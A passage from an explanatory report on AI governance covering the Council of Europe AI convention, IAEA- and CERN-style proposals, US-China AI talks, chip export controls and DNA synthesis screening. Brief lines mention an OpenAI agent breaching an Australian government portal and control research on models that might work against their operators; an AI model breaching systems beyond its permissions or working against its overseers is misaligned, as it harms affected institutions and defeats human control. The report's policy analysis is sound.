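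The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU, went further than the UN and wrote a treaty. Its Framework Convention on AI opened for signature in September 2024. Countries that ratify it must make sure the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, for example by assessing risks and giving people a way to complain. The United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025, the same week as the Paris summit.

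The convention is formally binding but has large gaps. It excludes national defence and most research before release, and governments can exempt national security activities. Each country also chooses how to apply the convention's principles to private companies. The convention would therefore affect frontier developers only through national laws, and a country that already has such laws may not need to change them. The United States signed under the Biden administration but is not obliged to carry out the treaty until it ratifies it.

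### An inspection agency, a shared laboratory and a treaty

Some people wanted institutions with far more power than any of these. The most familiar model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. A country tells the agency what nuclear material it has, and inspectors check the declaration with measurements, seals and cameras. The agency's board can report a violation to the UN Security Council.

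In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders proposed an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence. It would inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits, and restrict how developers could release their systems. UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported the idea a few weeks later but added that only member states could create such an agency. An advisory body he appointed decided in September 2024 not to recommend one yet. No government has proposed a founding statute. OpenAI's Sam Altman raised the idea again at the New Delhi summit, where the American delegation rejected global governance of AI.

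The comparison with nuclear power is useful because both technologies depend on scarce equipment. Uranium enrichment needs large plants, and frontier training needs large clusters of advanced chips, which inspectors could count. But while inspectors can weigh uranium, they have no similar way to count copies of a model. Better training methods also let developers reach a given ability with fewer chips, whereas the amount of uranium needed for a bomb hardly changes.

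Both supporters and critics of an AI agency modeled on the IAEA can cite the IAEA's history. Most countries accepted inspections of all their nuclear material only after a separate treaty came into force in 1970, 25 years after the first bomb. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a weapon four years later. Still, the agency has made it much harder for a country to build a bomb secretly, and an AI agency could be useful without working perfectly.

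Another proposal is a "CERN for AI", modelled on the European physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN's member countries share the cost of machines that none of them would build alone, and its scientists publish their results. Supporters of the proposal disagree about which parts of CERN to copy. Many European researchers want public laboratories and computing power so that universities can compete with companies. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a much stricter version, in which a secure international laboratory would be the only place allowed to develop the most advanced AI and member governments would stop everyone else from developing it.

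The EU has adopted at least the name of the first version. At the Paris summit, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen compared the EU's investment plans to a CERN for AI. Part of the €200 billion initiative would pay for four gigafactories to train very large models. This changes the proposal's content as well as its framing, because an exclusive laboratory would reduce the number of organisations racing to build frontier models, while the gigafactories are meant to add European ones.

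Campaigners for a treaty want to limit what AI anyone may build. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including several Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines" that no AI system or user may cross. A month later, Bengio, fellow computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and thousands of others called for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

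The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction, published one of the most detailed proposals in November 2025. It calls for the United States and China to lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in Biden's order and in SB 53. Anyone who owns more than about 16 top-end chips would have to keep them in monitored facilities.

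The limit is so strict that the cluster of 100,000 H100 chips described earlier, at 4 × 10^19 useful operations a second, would reach it in 25,000 seconds, or about seven hours. Sixteen of the same chips would need about five years, so the drafters could leave very small clusters alone without much risk of a secret training run.

No government with a leading AI developer has sponsored such a treaty. Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is a domestic bill that has not passed. The main obstacle is that each country fears a limit would hold it back more than its rival, a problem Gilad Abiri identified in weaker agreements. A way to verify compliance, perhaps with checks on chips, would reduce that fear but would not persuade a government that wants superintelligence and thinks it can control it.

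### Calls for a slower pace

The heads of the leading American companies moved closer to the treaty campaigners in the autumn of 2026. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman said he agreed, and both returned to the theme in essays on 30 November. This was a considerable change from March 2025, when the big developers were mostly asking Washington for lighter rules, though companies cannot conclude an agreement between states.

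Chinese specialists at a forum in Hong Kong that week opposed OpenAI and Anthropic's call to slow AI, according to DonanımHaber's Turkish report *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Gao Wen, who sits on a national AI advisory committee, said that development mattered more than anything else and that regulators should restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, argued that evidence and markets should set the pace, not powerful people with interests at stake.

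The Chinese experts did not dispute the danger. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated, said that AI had already begun to help build its successors, the process that worries Amodei and Altman most. Gong suggested treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and mandatory incident reporting. China's experts and America's executives therefore disagree about speed but have similar ideas about reporting accidents, the most concrete subject their governments have agreed to discuss.

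### What the United States and China agreed

American and Chinese officials held a formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They discussed technological risks and global governance, and China complained about American restrictions on its AI sector, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. Later that year Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Little further cooperation followed until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, when he and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue between their governments.

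TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* links the change to fears about cyberattacks, which grew after Anthropic held back its Mythos model to keep hackers from exploiting it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would draw up a protocol, in particular to keep such models away from "non-state actors", a goal rival governments can agree on more easily than limits on themselves.

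Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that officials from the two countries held their first dialogue on AI in September, during trade talks in the United States. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led the dialogue. A few days later, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, a channel for communicating about incidents, and another exchange by November.

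The United States and China did not fully agree on what to call the subject of their talks. The White House said that both leaders had accepted the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording" (Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*) and kept calling the talks an artificial intelligence dialogue.

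The agreement commits both sides to talk and to set up the channel, but it does not limit what either country may build, test or release. The Greek technology site InfoCom points out that the White House gave no date for the channel to open and did not specify which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said the United States and China would each first need to create a domestic system that requires large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and would need technical staff to run the channel. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

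The United States does not yet meet Triolo's first condition, because the federal guidance on control incidents is voluntary and California's law covers few incidents in which nobody is hurt. If the OpenAI agent that breached an Australian government portal had breached a Chinese one, the White House might have learned of it from the Chinese government, and an unexplained intrusion by American software could look like espionage.

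The channel also works only if governments answer it. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Because the dialogue is part of the trade consultations, a tariff dispute could interrupt it. China suspended nuclear arms control talks in 2024 over a separate dispute, American weapons sales to Taiwan.

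Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may be close to the most that US-China relations allow. He still sees value in it because officials who talk regularly may come to understand the risks better. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Bessent described a somewhat wider agenda on 10 November and expected the two governments to exchange good practice on "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". By then, the Trump administration had returned to the subject of the Bletchley summit in talks with China, the rival it usually cites as its reason for avoiding regulation.

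### Whether the November exchange took place

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen. Xi called on both governments to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). In an interview the next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

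This goes beyond the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons but is even less formal. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, neither government included it in a written statement, so it is unclear what counts as a "major" action or how directly a human must be involved in the decision.

Trump's own position is unclear. In Shenzhen he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. But Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report that he said he and Xi both wanted regulations. He may have meant that each country should write its own rules, which would fit both remarks and his preference for a deal with one rival over a UN-run system.

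The working exchange that the two governments had promised by November was separate from the leaders' conversation. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in advance that it would take place on 27 November, but that report is the only source for the date, and whether officials met that day remains unconfirmed. In an article for the Chinese outlet Caixin on 24 November, Abiri wrote that the next subject worth discussing was what developers must do before they release a system. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

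## Chip controls and DNA synthesis screening

Before 2025, some researchers hoped that AI chips could help the United States and China check each other's compliance with any future agreement to limit AI training. Congress is now close to requiring trackable chips, but mainly to keep them out of China. Screening of synthetic DNA orders, another proposal from the Biden years, still serves its original purpose after the change of government. Officials defend both measures as national security, so the two cases are a good test of whether that justification preserves a proposal's purpose.

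### Chips as a way to verify limits on training

In March 2023, Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, published a plan for detecting secret training runs. He wanted governments to have a way to enforce rules on developers at home and check whether other countries were keeping an agreement. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in its memory. Developers would keep records of their training runs, and inspectors would use the records to check that a declared run had produced the snapshots. Governments would also track who owned the chips, so that nobody could secretly build up a large stock.

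Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every chip, because a large training run uses so many. Suppose a developer uses 1% of a country's chips for a forbidden run and inspectors examine 300 chips at random. The chance that they miss every chip in the run is 0.99^300, or about 5%. But they can only sample chips they know about, so the plan depends on a nearly complete list of owners.

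American companies would also have been on that list. No government adopted the plan or any of the treaty proposals that would need such checks.

### How location verification works

Location verification checks that an exported chip is where its buyer said it would be. In the usual design, each chip contains a secret key. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs the number with its key and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and because the number is random, the reply cannot have been prepared in advance. The server also times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so the delay puts an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server.

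Suppose a buyer says its chips are in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and a server in Singapore times their replies. If a chip replies within 4 milliseconds, it is at most 600 km away, because a signal can travel no more than 1,200 km round trip in that time. The chip cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km from Singapore. A reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds, and about 26 through ordinary optical fibre.

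A slow reply proves much less than a fast one, because on a congested network chips in Johor and Shenzhen might both take 40 milliseconds to reply. Operators can also add delay, though they cannot remove it, so inspectors should treat a slow or missing reply as a reason to ask questions, not as proof of smuggling. The method also fails if someone extracts the chip's key and puts it in a computer in Singapore.

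Even a perfect location check would not show what a chip is computing or for whom. A chip in Johor would pass whether it was analyzing X-rays for a Malaysian hospital or training a model for a company in Beijing. To verify a limit on training, inspectors would still need something like Shavit's snapshots and records. Location checks could help them keep the list of chips complete, but only if the list included both chips that never leave the United States and chips that China makes for itself.

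### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration's most ambitious chip control was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department published on 15 January 2025, five days before Biden left office. As Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains, the department sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies could buy advanced chips almost freely. Most other countries faced caps, which could rise if providers met security standards and reporting rules or if a government reached an understanding with Washington. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could not buy the chips.

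The rule also restricted exports of model weights for the first time. It covered the weights of closed models above a compute threshold. In countries outside the top tier, only companies from top-tier countries could store these weights, and only in data centres with strict cybersecurity, physical security and staff vetting. This part of the rule was closest to the safety proposals of 2023, which also addressed the theft of weights.

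The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was dropping the rule. Nvidia, which sells most of the world's AI chips, had complained that the rule would manipulate markets and weaken American leadership, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls*. Sam Altman told senators that month that "winning diffusion instead of stopping diffusion" seemed roughly the right way to think about it. In an April letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, seven Republican senators had said the rule would push other countries towards cheap Chinese substitutes.

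The Diffusion Rule therefore shows that a security justification does not always protect a proposal. Commerce had justified the rule by national security and competition with China from the start, as it had the 2024 reporting rule. Opponents of the Diffusion Rule also appealed to competition with China. Commerce dropped the limits on sales to friendly countries, which cost American companies business, and the rules for storing model weights, but it kept the older ban on selling the best chips to China.

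Officials took much longer to replace the Diffusion Rule than to denounce it. Commerce sent a replacement to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March without a public explanation, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The Diffusion Rule stayed on the books, unenforced, for eighteen months, until 19 November 2026. During that time, companies were unsure which parts still applied because some provisions repeated older guidance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

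### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Chinese companies could not buy the most advanced chips, but they could apparently get around the controls without smuggling by renting time on those chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top ten importers of AI chips, partly to serve this demand. Location verification would not have detected this, because the chips were in the locations their owners reported.

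The Commerce Department released a rule on rented computing power on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. In its press release, BIS (2026), the department's export control bureau, described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies don't usually say this about their own rules. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets the wording as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

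An exporter needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other embargoed countries. This includes companies whose parent company is based there. Data centres that were already serving these customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or risk losing future supplies. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social networks. It also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved firms.

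The limit on rented computing power equals the combined peak performance of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier for the American cluster, those chips would perform about 3 × 10^17 useful operations a second and need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold for Biden's reporting duty. A limit this low makes sense if officials want Chinese companies to have as little computing power as possible, but they would not need it to find dangerous training runs.

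Much like the Biden administration's stalled proposal on identifying cloud customers, this rule requires data centres and exporters to investigate who owns their customers. But it covers only the customer's identity and how much computing power it rents, while the earlier proposal would also have required a report on the model being trained.

Commerce may have trouble defending the rule in court because it departs from the department's earlier advice on remote use. WilmerHale notes that the department had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it lacked this authority. The department now also claims that a 2023 rule already prohibited some of these rentals. That claim, which National Law Review openly doubts, could make companies liable for deals they had good reason to think were legal. Any successful challenge would send the question back to Congress.

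### The chip bills and the annual defence bill

Congress was working on chips too, through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Supporters want to attach three measures to it:

- The Chip Security Act would have Commerce require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad.
- The AI OVERWATCH Act would block sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell generation or better, and restrict Chinese firms' remote access to them.
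- The MATCH Act would press allies to stop selling certain chipmaking equipment to China, and extend American controls to their companies if negotiations failed.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, the bill would also require chipmakers to report credible information about diversion. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, pointed out that location verification was in Trump's AI Action Plan. The same month, the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China.

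The bills' prospects had looked doubtful. MeriTalk's *NDAA Drops AI Moratorium, TMF Renewal, but Packs Major Cyber Provisions* reports that a year earlier, in December 2025, Congress left the GAIN AI Act out of the defence bill. The act would have made chipmakers serve American customers before foreign ones, and Nvidia had lobbied against it with White House support. The same month, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips, one generation behind Blackwell, to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent, according to licensing records described in Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Tencent is now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

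These approvals are the clearest case in which the administration had to choose between keeping chips from China and helping an American company sell them, and it chose sales, at least for the older generation. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia has since stopped H200 shipments to China, so the decision has had less effect than one might expect from the number approved.

Politicians from both parties pushed for the bills. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) notes that all three were in the Senate's version of the defence bill. Administration officials had helped with the wording without endorsing the bills.

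Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, agreed on 3 December to include all three measures in the final text of the defence bill, according to people familiar with the private negotiations cited by Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. As of 4 December the negotiators had not published the text. Both chambers still had to pass the bill and Trump had to sign it, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

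Reports differ on how long the updated OVERWATCH Act would ban the most advanced chips. Lau and colleagues describe a permanent ban, while Eastland, writing three days later, gives a minimum of 18 months. She also reports that the Chip Security Act would accept either location tracking or inventory monitoring. Inventory monitoring could amount to little more than careful record-keeping, depending on what Commerce requires.

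### Industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, called the proposed security mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Nvidia weakened that objection on 30 November, three days before Huang testified in the Senate. It announced that foreign companies that rent out its chips would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the chips' location for American government audits. This shows that some form of tracking is practical, but not that it would stop a determined smuggler, who controls the building and the network and may find it easier to tamper with software than with a key inside the chip.

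Nvidia also argued in an August 2025 post by its head of security that built-in controls would give hackers a way in. This is a serious argument against a remote "kill switch", but it applies less to a chip that only signs a random number. An attacker who stole that chip's key could lie about its location, but the key alone would not let them run or disable the chip.

The economic objection is harder to answer. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Townhall, 2026), a former congressman regrets his 1998 vote to regulate commercial satellites like weapons. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising the fact. He thinks chip buyers will avoid American products too, and points out that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

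The satellite case is a reason for caution about controls that friendly customers resent, so it is a better argument against the Diffusion Rule than against a ban aimed at China. Huawei's figures are ambiguous. They count chips without measuring how powerful each one is, and Huawei was growing while hundreds of thousands of American chips that Washington had approved went unshipped. Controls may have created an opportunity for Huawei, but that opportunity remained after they were lifted. Supporters of the MATCH Act would add that satellite makers in 1998 could get their parts elsewhere, whereas China still wants foreign machines to make advanced chips.

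Neither these arguments nor the case for the bills is about AI safety. Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three, says "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". Chips that stay in the country would carry no such tag, so Washington could learn a good deal from the system about computing power in Malaysia but nothing about an unsafe training run at home. Beijing would not see the data, so it could not use it to check American promises. The technology might still be useful for a treaty one day, but Chinese officials would first have to trust chips that the United States designed to keep from them, and the controls give China more reason to make its own.

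### How suppliers screen DNA orders

Biologists routinely order custom DNA from specialist suppliers, who build it chemically from a sequence the customer sends. In 2002 scientists made poliovirus this way. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) dates private efforts against misuse to that experiment, and the first screening software for suppliers to the mid-2000s. Screening is therefore about fifteen years older than the AI proposals that later included it.

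A DNA supplier first compares each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If part of the sequence matches, staff investigate the customer, the institution and the intended use, then fill, delay or refuse the order. Most matches have innocent explanations, since vaccine researchers need pieces of dangerous viruses. The customer check often helps staff distinguish a hospital laboratory from an individual working in a rented garage.

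AI makes DNA synthesis screening both more valuable and more difficult. A chatbot may explain how to make a virus, but its user still needs the physical material, so a supplier can stop an attack that the model's developer failed to prevent. But Gammack warns in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that biological design software can change a sequence so that it no longer resembles anything in the screening database while keeping its dangerous function. Gammack, whose company makes synthetic DNA, wants binding rules because a supplier that skips the checks can win orders from those that don't.

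### From the 2024 framework to the 2026 policy

Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to write a screening framework and told agencies that fund life sciences research to make compliance a condition of their grants. OSTP published the framework on 29 April 2024. According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, researchers with federal life sciences funding would have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesis machines only from suppliers that followed the framework, though suppliers largely attested to their own compliance.

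When Trump revoked Order 14110, the screening framework stayed in place, as did other guidance that agencies had already issued. On 5 May 2025, his Order 14292 on the safety of biological research gave the White House science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework. EBRC's *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292* (2025), a comment from a group of engineering biologists, offered advice on how to assess screening and keep the standards up to date. The AI Action Plan that July kept the funding condition and called for enforcement instead of relying on suppliers' own assurances.

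The deadline passed in August 2025 with no new framework. According to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, the administration dropped the Biden framework, promised something stronger and then lost interest in biosecurity. Many suppliers continued to screen orders voluntarily.

In June 2026 an unusually broad group signed a letter asking Congress to make DNA synthesis screening compulsory. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), published by a think tank that helped organise the letter, lists the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI among the signatories, along with DNA manufacturers and security experts from both parties. They argued that AI could erode the "knowledge barriers" that have kept biological weapons out of reach, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*.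 The request was easy for the AI companies to make because the DNA synthesis industry would bear the cost.

The White House issued the new policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes it as stronger than the 2024 framework in several ways. Suppliers to federally funded researchers must run every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, through screening software that NIST has verified. They must also check their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must not make a sequence until verified software approves it, with limited exceptions for offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole university.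 The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The government shelved the DNA synthesis screening proposal for over a year, then revived it with penalties. Its purpose is largely the same. Suppliers must still stop dangerous orders, whether foreign or domestic, and most of the new duties fall on American laboratories and the companies that serve them.

### What the screening policy leaves out

The main gap is that private companies, privately funded laboratories and individuals do not have to buy from approved suppliers. This matters because terrorists are unlikely to have federal grants. Suppliers that serve both markets may screen everyone because it is simpler, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

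Kevin Esvelt of MIT thinks the policy will make misuse harder but that someone could still evade the 50-nucleotide minimum by ordering shorter pieces from several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the policy exempts machines already in laboratories, and that people can alter pathogens without ordering DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the change real progress but worries that NIST must write standards and test the screeners in a short time, with no assurance of enough money. All three comments appear in 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of an article in *Science*. NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* describes an existing programme that NIST can build on, but the policy gives the agency many more duties.

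Congress could close the main gap. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) describes a bill that Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026. It would direct the Commerce Department to require suppliers to screen their orders and customers. Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar joined him, and the House has its own bipartisan bill. Neither bill had become law by early December. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* notes that the Senate bill would cover every supplier that sells to American customers and would include audits and attempts to trick the screeners.

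An American law would also reach some foreign suppliers, since many want to sell in the United States. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects this to spread screening faster than diplomacy would. The law would not stop a supplier abroad from filling a dangerous order for a local customer, and about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, according to ChinaTalk. Hopkins also warns of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Consistent with JD Vance's argument about incumbents, large suppliers stand to gain from a rule that burdens cheaper rivals, but in this case those rivals save money by skipping the safety check.

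The two cases compare as follows.

| | Chip checks as first proposed | Chip Security Act and November rule | 2026 DNA policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | None | Members of both parties; Commerce, at White House direction | White House; bills from both parties |
| Does it bind? | It would, under a law or treaty | The rule does; the act would | Yes, for recipients of federal life sciences money |
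| Risk | Dangerous training runs in any country | China's use of American computing power | Dangerous pathogens and toxins, whoever orders them |
| People under scrutiny | All large owners of chips | Exporters, foreign data centres and their customers | Suppliers and their customers |
| Who sees the results | Inspectors, possibly from several countries | American officials and the companies | Suppliers, screeners and authorities such as the FBI |

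DNA screening was intended to protect national security from the start, while chip tracking took on that purpose later. This difference probably matters more than the national security label itself. The DNA policy fit the Trump administration's priorities without changes, whereas a chip-tracking system that also inspected American developers would have conflicted with them.

### The Action Plan's other safety measures

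Several other items in the July 2025 plan continued work that officials would have called AI safety a year earlier. The White House could assign this work, but only Congress could appropriate new money for it.

| Measure in the plan | What happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Test frontier models for national security risks | CAISI carried out more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, with a regular budget of about $10 million a year |
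| Write guidance on evaluating AI | NIST published AI 800-2, which foreign institutes have reused |
| Look for flaws and foreign influence in Chinese models | CAISI published assessments of DeepSeek and other models |
| Add AI to incident response plans | NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance on control incidents |
| Fund research on interpretability, control and robustness | The plan assigned a programme to the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA; whether it received new money is unclear |

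The research item is the most interesting of these because it kept a concern that no longer appeared in Lutnick's list of risks for CAISI. Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model and why it produces a particular answer. Control researchers look for ways to use a model safely even if it might be working against its operators. The plan justified both kinds of research by the needs of the armed forces, which cannot rely on unpredictable systems.

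A general and a researcher worried about human extinction could want the same experiments. They might disagree later if the results suggested that a model was too unpredictable to release just as a Chinese competitor was about to release a similar one.

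## Binding rules in the European Union, Britain and Canada

In the United States, officials kept parts of the old safety agenda by treating them as security issues. The European Union, Britain and Canada planned broader laws that would also address harms such as biased hiring software. By January 2025, the EU had enacted most of its plans, Britain had not published a bill, and Canada's bill had stalled in a parliamentary committee. All three then gave more weight to growth, and only the EU now has binding rules specifically for developers of frontier models.

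### What the EU withdrew and what it delayed

On 11 February 2025, the day JD Vance spoke in Paris, the European Commission announced that it would withdraw its AI Liability Directive. It had proposed the directive in September 2022 to help people sue over harm from AI. A job applicant who suspects that biased software rejected her, for example, rarely has the records to prove it. Under the directive, a court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. If the applicant proved that the company had breached its duties, the court could in some cases have presumed that the breach led to the rejection.

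The Commission said it made the decision because it saw no prospect of agreement between the European Parliament and member governments. The directive had made little progress in more than two years, and the Commission prepares its annual work programme well in advance, so the date alone is weak evidence of American pressure. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, denied that Washington was behind the decision and said the EU was cutting red tape for its own benefit.

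Another EU law, the revised Product Liability Directive of 2024, makes software companies liable for defects that injure people or damage their property. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It doesn't cover discrimination, so it does little for the rejected applicant.

The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems were already law, so the Commission could not simply drop them. They apply, for example, to AI that ranks job applicants, decides who gets credit, marks exams or helps the police. Companies must manage the risks of such a system, check its training data, keep logs, let humans oversee it and show that it complies before they sell it. Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, a year later.

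In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these AI Act duties in a package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), most of the duties will now start on 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months, and the rest on 2 August 2028, a delay of 12 months.

Calls for delay had come from European industry as well as American companies. Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, had argued in a 2024 report to the Commission that heavy technology rules were holding back European companies. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause covering both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. They said that unclear and overlapping rules would make it harder for Europe to compete. The Commission refused.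 When it later proposed a delay for high-risk systems alone, the main reason it gave was that the European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply.

The Omnibus, which postponed the duties, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before they were due to start.

Since 2 December 2026, the package has also barred companies from selling or operating AI systems in the EU that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. European legislators were therefore still willing to write new AI rules when they agreed about the harm.

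### Duties on general-purpose models

The rules for general-purpose models began to apply on schedule on 2 August 2025. They cover any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Obligations For GPAI Models Now Applicable* explains that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, identifies them mainly by the computing power used in training. It treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The American cluster described earlier, with 100,000 H100 chips, would perform that many operations in about 42 minutes.

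Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build products with it, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data.

Providers have more duties if their model poses "systemic risk", which roughly means that it could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes this above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. The same cluster would reach that number in just under three days. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that the model will pass it. It must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

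Developers usually work out how much computing power they need before they start training, so the Commission may learn of a large run before it begins, much as Biden intended the Commerce Department to. Unlike Biden's order, however, the EU rules do not require anyone to report a computing cluster.

The Commission also names a broader set of risks than most of the American bills do: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Some openly released models are exempt from part of the paperwork, but models with systemic risk are not.

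A provider that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The American company in the earlier example, with $1 billion in revenue, could have to pay $30 million, 30 times California's maximum fine for a violation.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks but gives little detail on how. Independent experts supplied that detail in a Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties began. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives companies an accepted way to show that they comply. Companies that don't sign must persuade the AI Office by other means.

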